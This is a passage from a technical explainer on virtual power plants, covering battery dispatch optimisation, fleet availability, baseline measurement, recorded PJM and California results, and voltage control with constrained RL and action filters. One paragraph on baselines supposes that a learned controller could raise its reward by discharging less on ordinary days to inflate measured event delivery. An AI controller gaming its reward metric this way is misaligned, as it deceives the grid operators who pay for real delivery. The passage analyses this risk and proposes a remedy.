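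A forecaster can update the range as well as the forecast. In one standard scheme, the permitted miss rate a starts at 10% and changes after each day by γ × (0.1 − m), where m is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it did not. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the rate from 0.100 to 0.091, so the next range is slightly wider. Each success raises the rate by 0.001, so nine successes undo the miss. Over a long run, the share of misses settles near 10% even if the weather or the installed capacity drifts, which is an advantage over fixed calibration. The scheme does very little against isolated storms. If one day in fifty is stormy, the range widens on the day after the storm and is usually back to normal well before the next one.

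The value of a faster forecast also depends on which resources can respond in time. At 16:05 on the Queensland afternoon, a five-minute estimate could have shown rooftop output falling, but too late to use emergency contracts that require three hours' notice. Home batteries can change their output within minutes if their scheduling software updates its plan quickly enough.

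## Turning a forecast into commands for thousands of devices

A forecast helps the grid only after the aggregator's software turns it into commands. For a fleet of home batteries, the software decides every few minutes whether each one should charge, discharge or wait. These decisions depend on one another. Energy a battery sells at 17:00 can't be sold again at 19:00. The aggregator has also promised its buyer a total, so if some batteries fall short, others have to make up the difference.

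### The dispatch problem

To write the optimiser's problem down, number the batteries i and the day's steps t, each Δ hours long. For every battery and step, the optimiser chooses a charging power c and a discharging power d, which together determine the stored energy e. The plan must meet four conditions:

- Energy balance: e(i, t+1) = e(i, t) + [η × c(i, t) − d(i, t) / η] × Δ, where η is the efficiency in each direction.
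- Power limits: c(i, t) and d(i, t) both lie between zero and the battery's rated power.
- Backup reserve: e(i, t) never exceeds the battery's capacity or falls below B(i), the energy that the customer keeps for a power cut.
- Promised delivery: at every step of the event, total discharging minus total charging, plus a shortfall s(t), is at least D(t), the power that the aggregator sold.

The cost to minimise is the sum over all steps of

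[π(t) × (total charging − total discharging) + K × s(t)] × Δ,

where π(t) is the price of energy and K is the penalty for each megawatt-hour of shortfall. The first term is negative when the fleet sells more than it buys, so minimising cost is the same as maximising revenue. Since prices and household demand are uncertain, a stochastic planner considers several scenarios, weights each by its probability and minimises the expected cost. The first command has to be the same in every scenario, because the software sends it before anyone knows which scenario will come true.

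These conditions can reduce how much a battery can supply even when nothing is broken. The California Energy Commission's *Staff Analysis of the DSGS Program 2024 Performance Data* (2025) covers Demand Side Grid Support, a state programme that pays VPPs made up of customers' batteries. In September 2024, the average participating home had batteries rated at 6.33 kW that stored about 14.3 kWh. If the customer keeps 20% in reserve and discharging loses 5%, a full battery can supply 10.8 kWh, or 5.4 kW throughout a two-hour event, which is 86% of its rated power.

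A virtual power plant can profit from breaking its promise if the penalty K is too low. *Stochastic Virtual Power Plant Dispatch via Temporally Aggregated Distributed Predictive Control* sets its penalty for unserved energy above the highest market price in any scenario. If K were $1,000 per megawatt-hour and another market paid $1,200, the cheapest plan would be to sell there and pay the penalty, leaving the grid operator short of power even though the optimiser was working correctly. The paper's planner also sets a hard lower limit on each battery's charge and adds a cost for deviating from a reference level. A high enough market price outweighs that cost, so a customer's backup needs the hard limit.

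The battery equation in the same paper multiplies discharge by the efficiency, whereas the usual form divides by it. At 95% efficiency each way, 10 kWh from the grid adds 9.5 kWh to the battery. The printed equation would then allow the battery to deliver the full 10 kWh, while the usual form gives 9.03 kWh. This may only be a misprint, but a planner that used the printed equation would overstate the energy available from each charge by about 11%.

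### Planning again as conditions change

With model predictive control, the software solves this problem again at every step. Suppose that at 17:00 a fleet appears to hold 100 MWh above its customers' backup reserves, and its operator has committed to deliver 40 MW from 18:00 to 20:00. That delivery needs 80 MWh, so the software plans to sell the other 20 MWh before 18:00, at 20 MW. At 17:15, after 5 MWh of sales, new readings show 88 MWh left instead of the expected 95. The software then cuts the early sales to about 11 MW to keep 80 MWh for the commitment. Under the original plan, the fleet would have run out of energy above the reserves at about 19:50.

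Replanning cannot recover energy that the fleet has already sold. If the correction had arrived at 18:00, the fleet would have been 7 MWh short with no time to recharge. Replanning also requires feedback from the devices, which can be hard to get. Almassalkhi and colleagues explain that VPPs broadcasting commands to their whole fleet have difficulty measuring the response in real time, because every device would have to report constantly. Such VPPs often rely on predictions instead. In EnergyHub's thermostat test, for example, the software did not correct its timetables from live readings.

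The size of the problem also limits how often the software can solve it. With 10,000 batteries, 288 five-minute steps, and three quantities for each battery at each step, one scenario has 8.64 million unknowns. The method in the stochastic dispatch paper groups time steps and splits the remaining work by device and scenario. In the paper's simulations, this more than halved the computing time. The method also calculates a limit on how much worse the simplified plan can be than the full one.

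### When part of the planner is learned

A learned policy turns the forecast, prices and battery states directly into commands. Those commands aren't guaranteed to meet the four conditions unless the designers add the conditions back. Power ratings and backup reserves are fairly easy to restore, since the software can cap each battery's command before sending it. Limits on the local network take more work, as the next section explains. The promised delivery is harder because it depends on the total across all the batteries. If the caps block 1,000 batteries, the other 9,000 need new commands, and a policy that handles each battery separately can't work them out.

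A trained policy is also harder to adapt than an optimiser when the terms change. If a customer raises the backup reserve from 20% to 50%, an optimiser needs one new number. A policy trained only on batteries with a 20% reserve has not been trained on the new setting, so the developer has to make the reserve an input and vary it during training. The same applies to a new tariff or a longer event.

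Alternatively, the aggregator can keep the optimiser and use a learned model only to predict how devices will respond, for instance how far a home's demand will fall if its thermostat rises by 2 °C. The optimiser still enforces the hard limits, but it tends to select homes whose response the model overestimates. Suppose 10,000 homes would each deliver 2 kW, and the model's predictions have normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 kW. If the optimiser picks the 5,000 homes with the highest predictions, their average prediction is 2.4 kW, so the aggregator expects 12 MW and gets 10 MW. Because the errors average zero across all homes, the developer needs to compare predictions with delivery in the selected homes to detect the problem.

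### Overestimated availability

Availability is the share of the fleet that can respond when the command arrives. A fleet of 10,000 batteries rated at 5 kW each has a nominal capacity of 50 MW. If 90% are online and 85% of those have usable charge, the expected output is 50 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 38.25 MW. An aggregator that sold the full 50 MW would fall short by almost a quarter even in normal conditions.

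Random failures of individual batteries hardly change this result. If each battery independently has a 76.5% chance of delivering its full 5 kW, the standard deviation of the total is

5 kW × √(10,000 × 0.765 × 0.235) ≈ 212 kW, or about 0.2 MW.

An error in the assumed rates has a greater effect. If 85% of the batteries are online instead of 90%, the fleet loses 2.1 MW, ten times the standard deviation.

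Common-cause failures, in which one fault or condition disables many devices together, are larger still. If one vendor made 40% of the batteries and its servers go down, the fleet loses 4,000 × 0.765 × 5 kW = 15.3 MW, leaving just under 23 MW. A safety margin of three standard deviations, calculated as if devices fail independently, would cover about 0.6 MW of that loss. Including a 1% chance of the vendor outage raises the overall standard deviation to about 1.5 MW, but this figure is also a poor guide because the fleet loses either nothing or 15 MW to the outage.

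Real fleets can be more concentrated than this. Tesla's *What Is a Virtual Power Plant?* attributes nearly 500 MW of the 535 MW in California's July 2025 test to homes with the company's Powerwall batteries. But Tesla aggregated only a third of the participating batteries and Sunrun aggregated the rest, according to pv magazine USA's *100,000 residential batteries in California tested as one distributed power plant* (2025). A grid operator that bought from both companies to spread its risk would still depend heavily on one manufacturer.

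Aggregators expected larger load reductions in the heat of summer 2025 than they achieved, according to *Load Management Event Performance (Summer 2025) and Associated Next Steps* (Langbein, 2025), a presentation from the grid operator PJM. PJM told them to base their estimates on the right type of day, the hour and recent information from customers, instead of simply reporting the amount they had nominated. The presentation covers demand response in general, in which customers reduce their electricity use on request, and does not attribute the errors to learned models.

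### Wrong charge readings and customers who opt out

A battery's electronics estimate its state of charge by tracking the current flowing in and out, and small errors accumulate until the estimate is corrected. If the reading is 10 percentage points too high, the average Californian battery described above has 1.4 kWh less than its software assumes. At 5.4 kW, it runs out about 15 minutes before the end of a two-hour event. Batteries with more charge than expected can partly compensate if the errors are random, but if one firmware version makes every reading too high, the batteries run out early together and the operator sees the loss only near the end of the event.

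That example is a calculation, but AEMO (2021) reported a related fault in the field, during an Australian trial called the VPP Demonstrations. Firmware upgrades changed settings, and some VPPs delivered too little. No forecasting model could have predicted the shortfall without information about the upgrades.

Customers can also withdraw their devices. Tesla's *Results* (2025) explains that households in the ConnectedSolutions programme can opt out of individual events. Almassalkhi and colleagues warn of mass opt-outs. These are a concern rather than a measured effect, but the payments at stake are small. California's Power Saver programme, for example, pays $20 to $100 a year. A model trained mostly on data from mild evenings could overestimate how many customers will stay. If it predicts 95% and only 85% stay on the third evening of a heatwave, delivery is more than 10% below the forecast.

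Something similar may already happen among PJM's customers. Langbein's instructions for the following winter state that customers should not decide for themselves whether a reduction is "economic" once PJM has called for it, which suggests that some had been doing so.

### Demand that comes back

Turning up a thermostat postpones some of the cooling. When Almassalkhi and colleagues raised every thermostat in their simulated fleet at once, all the running air conditioners switched off and the fleet's demand fell from 3 MW to zero. The houses then warmed for about two hours until they reached the new setting and the air conditioners started cycling again.

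Restoring the old thermostat settings all at once makes demand jump, because every house is now too warm and all the air conditioners run together. If they normally run half the time and draw 3 MW on average, they would draw 6 MW until the houses began to reach their set temperatures. This figure is calculated from an assumed running time, not measured in the field. An event that ends at 19:00 could create a second peak just after sunset. Utilities have long planned around this rebound, and returning the thermostats in small groups spreads it out.

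Batteries also cause a rebound in demand if they recharge from the grid. After delivering 38.25 MW for two hours, the example fleet would need about 85 MWh to refill, allowing for 5% losses in both charging and discharging. Spread over four hours, that adds 21 MW to late-evening demand. Recharging from solar the next day avoids this but leaves customers with less backup power overnight.

An optimiser accounts for the rebound only if its equations describe the rebound and its plan extends past the end of the event. The equivalent mistake in RL is to stop counting the reward at 19:00. The policy is then rewarded for the full reduction but not penalised for the rebound, which falls outside the training episode, so more training will not correct the mistake.

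### Batteries that are empty when a storm arrives

Arbitrage means charging a battery when electricity is cheap and discharging it when electricity is expensive. A controller rewarded only for arbitrage will probably empty the battery every evening. This is usually harmless, but it leaves no backup power if a storm causes an outage that night.

Suppose a battery has 10 kWh left and selling it would earn $3. The household values backup power at $5 per kilowatt-hour, so an outage with an empty battery would cost it $50. On an ordinary night with a 0.2% chance of an outage, the expected loss from selling is 10 cents, so selling makes sense. On a stormy night with a 20% chance, the expected loss is $10, so the battery should keep its charge. Selling is worthwhile only when the chance of an outage is below 6%. A controller trained with a reward that omits backup power would sell on both nights.

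Besides the $50 loss in its reward, the controller needs storm warnings as an input and enough storms in its training data to learn what the warnings mean. If one night in 200 is stormy, the average chance of an outage is about 0.3%, so the expected loss is 15 cents a night. Without a warning, the best policy is therefore still to sell every night.

A fixed rule is simpler. When a storm warning arrives, the software can raise the backup reserve B(i) to a full charge, which stops the sale at any price. The VPP then loses capacity, possibly on an evening when the grid is also short. If a warning covers half the homes in the example fleet, the fleet's deliverable power falls from 38.25 MW to about 19 MW. The aggregator therefore has to allow for storms when it makes the promise.

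The numbers in this storm example are illustrative, and the failure is modelled. The closest field evidence, from AEMO's VPP trial, concerns a different pair of objectives. AEMO found that energy prices could draw batteries away from promised frequency services, which require a battery to keep some stored energy and some spare room. Operators mostly kept their batteries available for those services. pv magazine Australia's *Consumers’ solar and batteries help stabilise grid during minimum demand record* quotes an AEMO executive as saying that VPPs put availability for frequency markets ahead of arbitrage, and that this made their behaviour harder to forecast as they grew.

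### How a wrong baseline changes the result

Measured delivery is the baseline minus the meter reading, so an error in the baseline causes an error of the same number of kilowatts in measured delivery, and usually a larger percentage error. If a home would have used 3 kW and the event cuts this to 2 kW, the true delivery is 1 kW. If the baseline is 10% too high, at 3.3 kW, measured delivery is 1.3 kW, which is 30% too high. If the baseline is 10% too low, at 2.7 kW, measured delivery is 0.7 kW.

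A baseline can easily be too low or too high. One that averages recent days will be too low on the hottest day of the month, when homes would have used more than the average. Some methods scale the baseline to the customer's use earlier that day, so cooling a house before the event raises the baseline and makes the later reduction look larger.

A meter on the battery measures its output, but not how much it would have discharged anyway to supply the house. In California in 2024, home batteries discharged at 56% of their rated power during events. The California Energy Commission subtracted their average discharge at the same hours on days without events and found an increase equal to 33.5% of rated power, so about two fifths of the output was normal operation. The commission warns against treating either percentage as a performance score, because customers deliberately keep some capacity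 for themselves.

The programme's payment rules use a simpler baseline of 0.074 kW for each kilowatt-hour of storage, or about 1 kW for a typical home. This was close to the measured baseline, which averaged 0.98 kW from 4 to 9 p.m. in September 2024. But events often fell in the hour ending at 8 p.m., when batteries were already discharging more for their owners. In July 2024, homes discharged 3.41 kW on average during events, of which 1.75 kW was additional by the measured baseline. Under the simpler baseline, homes would have been credited with about 2.4 kW, over a third more.

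Other rules undercount what batteries deliver. Leap (2026), an aggregator that benefits from generous counting, claims that low baselines and the lack of credit for exported power cut the counted capacity of Californian batteries by more than 70%. The mechanism is plausible. If a battery discharges 4 kW while the house uses 1.5 kW, the other 2.5 kW goes to the grid. Rules that ignore exports credit the battery with at most 1.5 kW. If the battery also supplies part of the house's demand on ordinary evenings, the baseline is lower and so is the credit.

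A third problem is that customers can meet their commitments without cutting much demand. Many PJM customers commit to bring their demand down to a fixed level. A factory that promises to go from 10 MW to 6 MW, for example, can fulfil that 4 MW commitment by cutting 0.2 MW if it is using 6.2 MW when the call comes. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, these customers' demand was already low when PJM called on them. *Summer 2025 Demand Response Performance* (2025), by PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, explains that they generally met their commitments while providing very little additional reduction.

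A learned controller could exploit these rules without anyone intending it to. If its reward is the measured increase in battery discharge over ordinary days, it can raise the reward by discharging less on ordinary days. This lowers the baseline, so the measured increase at the next event is larger even though the grid gains nothing extra during the event. This risk follows from the payment formula and is not an observed case. A developer can remove the incentive by measuring the baseline on homes that the controller doesn't operate.

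### What fleets promised and what they delivered

California's test ran from 7 to 9 p.m. on 29 July 2025. The aggregators scheduled it to check their fleets before the late-summer peak. In *Assessing VPP Performance*, Hledik, Peters and Lohiya (2025) calculated an average output of 535 MW, steady for the full two hours. They work for the Brattle Group, a consultancy, and prepared the analysis for Sunrun and Tesla using five-minute data from the two companies. The 535 MW is raw battery output with no baseline subtracted. They compared it with output the day before and concluded that most of it was additional.

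Brattle later put the figure at 539 MW, about 1.9% of the grid's net peak demand, according to Latitude Media's *Running the numbers on Tesla and Sunrun’s massive California VPP test*. Batteries in the state programme supplied about 475 MW of that, more than 88%. The California Energy Commission calculated that homes in the programme supplied 411 MW above their measured baselines in July 2025. The 411 MW figure is a price-weighted average over the month's events, so it is not an exact check on the test, but it suggests that the aggregators' claim was broadly right and that the raw figure somewhat overstated the gain. The commission also relied on data from the providers' batteries rather than utility meters.

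Neither analysis gives how much the aggregators had promised for that evening. The providers had estimated 707 MW of enrolled storage in July, but this includes businesses as well as homes, so it is not a fair comparison for the 411 MW. The test showed that a large fleet could hold a steady output when its operators had chosen the date, which is easier than responding to an emergency. Sunrun (2026) says that its batteries in northern California have also worked under less convenient conditions, responding more than 50 times between July and October 2025 when local demand neared the network's capacity. It cites an outside evaluation that found they closely followed the utility's instructions.

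The heat dome over the eastern United States in June 2025 provides a better comparison of promise and delivery. PJM called on demand response on three consecutive days, and Langbein gives the results against committed capacity:

| Date | Committed | Delivered | Share delivered | Share for aggregators alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | 1,387 MW | 876 MW | 63% | 63% |
| 24 June | 4,053 MW | 2,936 MW | 72% | 64% |
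| 25 June | 1,687 MW | 1,041 MW | 62% | 60% |

Monitoring Analytics reached a similar result using baselines. Customers delivered 25,796 MWh over the three days, 70% of the expected 36,842 MWh. Because the two methods agree, the shortfall is unlikely to be just a baseline error. However, the monitor's payment figures for the same days list 31,642 MWh of relief, 23% more than its performance figures, and the presentation does not explain the difference.

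On 24 June, utilities with their own programmes delivered 699 MW against a commitment of 549 MW, or 127%, so the heat did not make under-delivery inevitable. Langbein does not explain why they did so much better than the aggregators. The aggregators faced no penalty for their shortfall because the events did not meet PJM's formal conditions for assessing performance, so K in the dispatch problem was zero for those hours. PJM did plan to reduce the capacity that some aggregators could offer in a later auction. Those that had delivered less than 85% would have to show they could do better or accept a lower figure based on their summer results.

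Some public claims about the heat dome gave VPPs credit for a larger contribution. SEIA (2026), the American solar industry's trade association, cites a remark by Mark Christie, then chair of the federal energy regulator, that VPPs had supported PJM with 5 GW of power and load shifting. That is more than the total commitments in PJM's programme on 24 June, and 70% more than the programme delivered. Christie may have counted resources outside the programme.

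Sunrun (2025) announced that its home batteries supplied more than 340 MW on the evening of 24 June in response to the heat. The batteries were in California, New York, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Puerto Rico, all outside PJM's territory. In August, Sunrun (2025) reported that 325 MW of that evening's output came from California. If the two figures use the same measure, the other four places together supplied only about 15 MW. Readers can therefore infer little from PJM's results about how home batteries perform in a heat dome, or from Sunrun's total about how much the batteries helped the East.

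AEMO's VPP Demonstrations were much smaller but give more detail about causes. AEMO, which operates the market and had no fleet of its own to promote, reports that the trial included eight portfolios with 31 MW of capacity and about 7,150 customers, all using batteries. It found that VPPs kept up to 10% of their capacity spare to help them deliver what they had promised. In the 10,000-battery example, holding back 10% means promising 34.4 MW of the expected 38.25 MW. The 3.8 MW margin would easily cover random device failures and a modest error in the share online, but it would cover only a quarter of the loss from the vendor outage.

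The VPPs' own forecasts of their performance were most accurate one hour ahead, which supports replanning during the day. AEMO traced under-delivery to the firmware changes and also to batteries that received conflicting signals at the same time, such as one to respond to a price and another to support the frequency. The software needs a clear rule for which command takes priority, because better forecasts would not fix these conflicts.

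## Keeping a learned controller within voltage and line limits

The basic dispatch problem includes each battery's own ratings but not the voltage and line limits of the local grid. Designers of learned controllers have tried training the controller to avoid violations, checking each command before it goes out, and proving mathematically how far a neural network can exceed the limits. These methods have to do better than the much simpler protection provided by fixed rules inside each inverter and limits set by the network company.

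### Why exported solar raises the voltage

Voltage falls along a cable in the direction that power flows, because the cable has resistance. Heavy evening use therefore lowers the voltage at the far end of a street, and solar exports at noon raise it because they flow the other way.

Engineers usually give voltage in per unit (p.u.), as a fraction of its nominal value. On a 230-volt network, 1.05 p.u. is 241.5 volts. For a line from point i to point j with resistance r and reactance x (the opposition that comes from the line's magnetic field), Huang, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination*, use the standard equation

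V_j² = V_i² − 2(rp + xq) + (r² + x²)ℓ,

where ℓ is the square of the current, and p and q are the active and reactive power flowing towards j. Active power runs the appliances. Reactive power flows into magnetic and electric fields and back out in every cycle of the alternating current, so it delivers no energy on balance, but it still changes the voltage.

The last term is usually small enough to drop. When both voltages are close to 1, V_j² − V_i² is about 2(V_j − V_i), so V_j ≈ V_i − (rp + xq). Counting exports as positive reverses the sign and gives the linear voltage model

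v = v0 + Rp + Xq,

where v0 is the voltage when the house exports nothing. In a street with many houses, R and X become tables of numbers, because each house also affects the voltage of its neighbours. As *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (2026) explains, these numbers depend both on the electrical properties of the lines and on how the lines connect. They change when the utility switches a street over to another transformer.

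Suppose v0 = 1.03, R = 0.5 and X = 0.4, and a house exports p = 0.10, all in per unit. The voltage is 1.08, above a limit of 1.05. If the inverter absorbs 0.075 of reactive power (q = −0.075), the voltage drops to 1.05 and the household loses no solar energy. But the cable and the inverter carry both kinds of power. Their loading is √(p² + q²), which rises from 0.10 to 0.125, so correcting the voltage can overload a line that is already near its limit. An inverter rated at 0.10 couldn't make this correction. It could instead cut its active output to 0.08, which would leave room to absorb 0.06 of reactive power and bring the voltage down to 1.046.

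Charging a car makes p negative and lowers the voltage. Huang, Yang and Wang simulate a network with solar panels at 80% of its connection points and cars charging overnight, so their controller has to keep the voltage from rising too high at midday and falling too low after dark.

### Droop rules and operating envelopes

A droop rule is a fixed line or curve, stored in the inverter, that sets the inverter's output based on the voltage it measures. One such rule might absorb 1.5 units of reactive power for every unit of voltage above 1.02. In the example above, if the inverter is large enough for the extra loading, the voltage settles where v = 1.08 − 0.4 × 1.5 × (v − 1.02), which gives v = 1.0575. This removes three quarters of the excess over the limit. A steeper rule would remove more, though it may overshoot if the inverter responds with a delay. Other droop rules cut active power when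 the voltage is high.

The rule needs no forecast, network model or server connection, so it keeps working when communications fail. It also partly corrects for unknown cables. If the true R is 0.6, the uncontrolled voltage is 1.09 and the rule lowers it to about 1.064. Because the inverter responds to the actual voltage, the error shrinks from 0.01 to 0.006. However, an inverter that measures only its own voltage can't get help from a neighbour with spare capacity.

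Operating envelopes do use information about the whole street. *Prosumer-Centric Flexible Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Low-Voltage Distribution Networks* (Mishra, Hota and colleagues, 2026) describes a dynamic operating envelope as a varying limit on imports and exports that the network company calculates and imposes on each customer. In the example, the company would set the house's export limit at 0.04, since 1.03 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 1.05. The aggregator may then operate freely below that limit. This suits a VPP because the aggregator usually doesn't know R or v0, while the network company at least has records from which to estimate them.

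*Robust Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Unbalanced Three-Phase Distribution Systems* (de Carvalho, Capitanescu and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional calculations check the network only at the edge of the envelope, where every customer uses the full allowance. It is therefore less clear that the network will stay within its limits as long as every customer stays within the envelope, which is what Mishra and colleagues state.

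This matters because most streets have three live wires, called phases, and export on one phase can lower the voltage on another. In an invented example, the voltage on phase A is 1.03 + 0.5p_A − 0.2p_B. If the customers on both phases export their full allowance of 0.06, it is 1.048. If the customers on phase B stop exporting, it rises to 1.06, although everyone is still inside the envelope. A VPP could easily cause this by discharging batteries that happen to be on one phase. The robust calculation covers every combination inside the envelope, so here it would cut phase A's allowance to 0.04. De Carvalho and colleagues examine the trade-off between violations and envelope size in simulations with Belgian data.

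Envelopes also depend on how they are calculated. De Carvalho, Capitanescu and colleagues (2026), in *Allocation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Radial Distribution Networks*, found that envelopes differ significantly between linear and non-linear network models, and according to whether voltage or overheating is the tighter limit. *Risk Assessment of Fair Multi-Period Dynamic Operating Envelopes under Uncertainty* (2026) states that envelopes are not meant to prevent every voltage violation. It tests them on up to 1,000 random scenarios for each design and mix of conditions, such as mostly sunny hours or mostly evening peaks, and measures how often and how badly the network exceeds its limits. An envelope calculated from a forecast is subject to the forecast's errors, including the cloud and demand errors that affected AEMO.

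### Training with a limit on violations

Constrained RL gives the controller a second number to watch besides its reward. At each step t it receives a reward r(t) and a cost c(t), which might be how far the voltage is outside its band. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(t)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(t)] ≤ d,

where E is the average over all the situations the policy might meet, γ discounts later steps, and d is the permitted total of violations. The usual method folds the limit into the objective with a multiplier λ. Writing J_r for the expected reward and J_c for the expected cost, the Lagrangian is

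L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d).

Training adjusts the policy to increase L. After each batch of experience, it also replaces λ with max(0, λ + η × (C − d)), where C is the cost just observed and η is a small step size. λ acts as a penalty on violations that rises while the policy exceeds its allowance, d, and falls when the policy is within it, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right penalty.

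The constraint applies to the average violation, which is a serious weakness for a power network. An average violation of 0.001 p.u. per step allows the voltage to be 1.051 p.u. all day against a limit of 1.05, which hardly matters. It also allows a policy that stays within the limit for 99 days and then holds the voltage at 1.15 p.u., or 264.5 volts, throughout the hundredth, which could well be the day of a storm or record heat. A limit on the average violation over the worst 5% of steps would distinguish the two policies, because that average is 0.001 p.u. for the first and 0.02 p.u. for the second. Even this stricter limit requires training data that include the bad day.

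In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026) also criticise RL systems that estimate only the average future reward. They say that Lagrangian methods often oscillate and are, at best, safe only after training has converged. Their method estimates the whole distribution of outcomes, and trains a classifier to recognise unsafe actions and a second policy to replace them. They test it in simulation on a 123-bus feeder (a bus is a point where lines or customers connect) and describe the resulting safety bounds as probabilistic "soft" guarantees.

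Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, compare constrained and ordinary RL on a common set of simulated power systems. One of the tasks resembles a small VPP. Four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads sit on a 141-bus network, and each device has a controller that sees its own voltage, its neighbours' voltages and a short summary of the whole network. The controllers act every half hour for a day and share a reward for reducing the power lost in the wires. Each learned method had five training runs from different random starting points, and every method was tested on 30 days per run. The last three columns give the number of half-hour steps per day, out of 48, in which the voltage left its band:

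| Controller | Power lost (MW) | Familiar conditions | Tightened band | Heavier demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL with a voltage penalty | 0.1974 | 0 | 4.91 | 0.23 |
| RL with the penalty doubled | 0.1974 | 0 | 4.91 | 0.23 |
| Droop rule | 0.2031 | 0 | 5.97 | 0.33 |
| Constrained RL | 0.2051 | 0.007 | 7.94 | 0.83 |
| No control | 0.2052 | 0 | 8.73 | 0.93 |

In Pan and colleagues' test under familiar conditions, the network stayed within a voltage band of 0.94 to 1.06 even without control, so a perfect score there is not evidence that a controller is safe. When they narrowed the band to 0.96 to 1.04, ordinary RL had 44% fewer violations than no control, the droop rule had 32% fewer and constrained RL only 9% fewer.

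The narrower band changed the scoring but not the commands, so the test measures how much margin each controller happened to leave. Ordinary RL probably left the most because reducing the current in the wires served both its aims, cutting losses and reducing the voltage drop towards the far end. Constrained RL may have done badly because violations were so rare in training that λ had almost nothing to respond to, which would also explain why doubling the penalty made no difference. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, describe this as a general problem, in which the safety signal becomes sparser as the policy becomes safer.

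The voltage in this task never rose above 1.000 per unit, even when Pan and colleagues doubled the solar capacity. The results therefore cover only undervoltage and do not show how any of the controllers would handle a street where many homes export solar power.

A second task involved six flexible loads on a 33-bus network. Without control, this network did break its voltage limits, with an average of 0.207 buses outside the band at each step. A droop rule cut this to 0.070, constrained RL to 0.017 and ordinary RL to 0.0003. The reward was again for low losses, so pursuing the economic aim also helped keep voltages within limits.

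The ranking reversed when cost and line limits conflicted. In a transmission task, the controller had to choose which of 54 power stations to run, and the cheapest choice overloaded the lines. Ordinary RL cost £1.58 million a day and overloaded a line in 35.5% of steps. Constrained RL cost £3.50 million a day and did so in 5.9%. When Pan and colleagues cut the line ratings to 85%, the overload rates rose to 49.3% and 15.6%. Running every power station cost £4.34 million a day and caused overloads in 3.5% of steps with normal ratings and 5.0% with reduced ones. The permitted number of violations, d, was zero in this task, so setting d = 0 does not ensure that the trained policy will avoid violations.

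A VPP that trades on price is closer to the transmission task, because high prices encourage every battery on a street to discharge at once. *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with car charging. It simulates four stations with ten chargers each on a 33-bus network. Each charger can charge or discharge a car at up to 22 kW, and the controllers act every five minutes for a day. The network company doesn't share its full model. Each station sees only the voltage and load at its own bus and directly connected buses, along with prices, its solar output and its cars' needs. During training, however, the part of the system that evaluates actions combines the observations of all four stations.

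One study compared constrained RL with three kinds of unconstrained RL over 100 test days, using charging records from Caltech and solar data from the Australian network company Ausgrid. The average voltage violation was 0.0042 p.u. per step with constrained RL, compared with 0.0061, 0.0078 and 0.0093 for the unconstrained methods. The reduction is between 31% and 55%, depending on the comparison, and the paper's summary gives about 45%. The 31% reduction relative to MAPPO is the most informative because MAPPO is the same basic algorithm without the constraint. But the new controller also had a transformer network to interpret recent history, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the constraint. The new controller also reduced energy cost from $140.60 to $133.50 a day and unmet charging demand from 0.76 to 0.58 kWh per car.

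Violations fell but did not stop, and the average of 0.0042 could reflect either small, constant violations or an occasional deep drop. Huang, Fan and colleagues also combine undercharged cars and voltage violations into a single measure, so the policy may accept more of one to reduce the other. Huang, Yang and Wang avoid this in their work on community batteries by estimating each kind of violation separately, though their limits still apply to expected totals. The car-charging study does not include a droop rule, which would have been a useful and easy comparison.

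Low violation rates during training can also mislead. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) measured violations while people corrected some of the learner's actions, and it cautions that the low rates do not show that the policy would be safe without those corrections. Once training ends, λ no longer plays a role. The policy maps inputs to commands, and nothing in the method stops a bad one. A droop rule at least responds to the voltage at every moment, and an envelope sets a limit for each period instead of an allowance to use over many days.

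### Checking each command before it goes out

An action filter sits between the controller and the devices and changes any command that would break a limit. A common design replaces the proposed action a with the closest safe action a′:

minimise ‖a′ − a‖² subject to v0 + Rp′ + Xq′ ≤ 1.05,

where a′ consists of p′ and q′. A full version also includes the lower voltage limit, the line limits and the rating of each device.

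Exporting 0.10 would raise the house's voltage to 1.08. If the filter may change only active power, it cuts p to 0.04, which brings the predicted voltage to 1.03 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 1.05. If it may change both active and reactive power, it moves them in proportion to R and X. The excess is 0.03, so the step is 0.03 / (0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.073, which gives p′ = 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.073 = 0.063 and q′ = −0.4 × 0.073 = −0.029. The household keeps 63% of its output instead of 40%. The closest action doesn't necessarily save the most solar energy. Absorbing more reactive power would save more, so a designer may want to weight changes in p more heavily than changes in q.

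The filter applies to every command, whatever produced it, so it can keep the network within its limits even if the controller has never encountered a storm. This protection depends on the filter's model of the network being right. If the true R is 0.6, the house that the filter has cut to 0.04 has a voltage of 1.03 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 1.054, which is over the limit. With the version that also uses reactive power, the voltage is slightly higher, at 1.056, because that version leaves more active power on the line.

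Such errors matter more with a learned controller. If exports earn money, the controller will often try to export more than the network can take, and the filter will often hold the voltage right at the estimated limit. Any underestimate of the voltage then causes a violation. The same error would do no harm on a street where the voltage was usually 1.00 per unit.

The simplest remedy is to add a margin. If R might be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6, the filter can use 0.6 and allow an export of 0.033. The household then gives up another 0.007 of output, which is unnecessary if R is 0.5. The margin needed depends on the source of the error.

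Using a linear model seems to introduce little error. *Controller- and Communication-Aware Flexibility Margins for Electric Distribution Networks* (2026) used one to calculate the largest disturbance its controller could withstand, then checked the result with the non-linear equations. The network stayed within limits for all 212 disturbances at half and three quarters of that size, and non-linear effects shifted the boundary only modestly.

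Missing or poor data can cause much larger errors. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) estimates voltages from smart meters without a central network model, and its typical errors are about 2% to 4%. The gap between v0 and the limit in the example is only 0.02, so a filter that allowed for these errors would block all exports, while one that ignored them would offer little protection.

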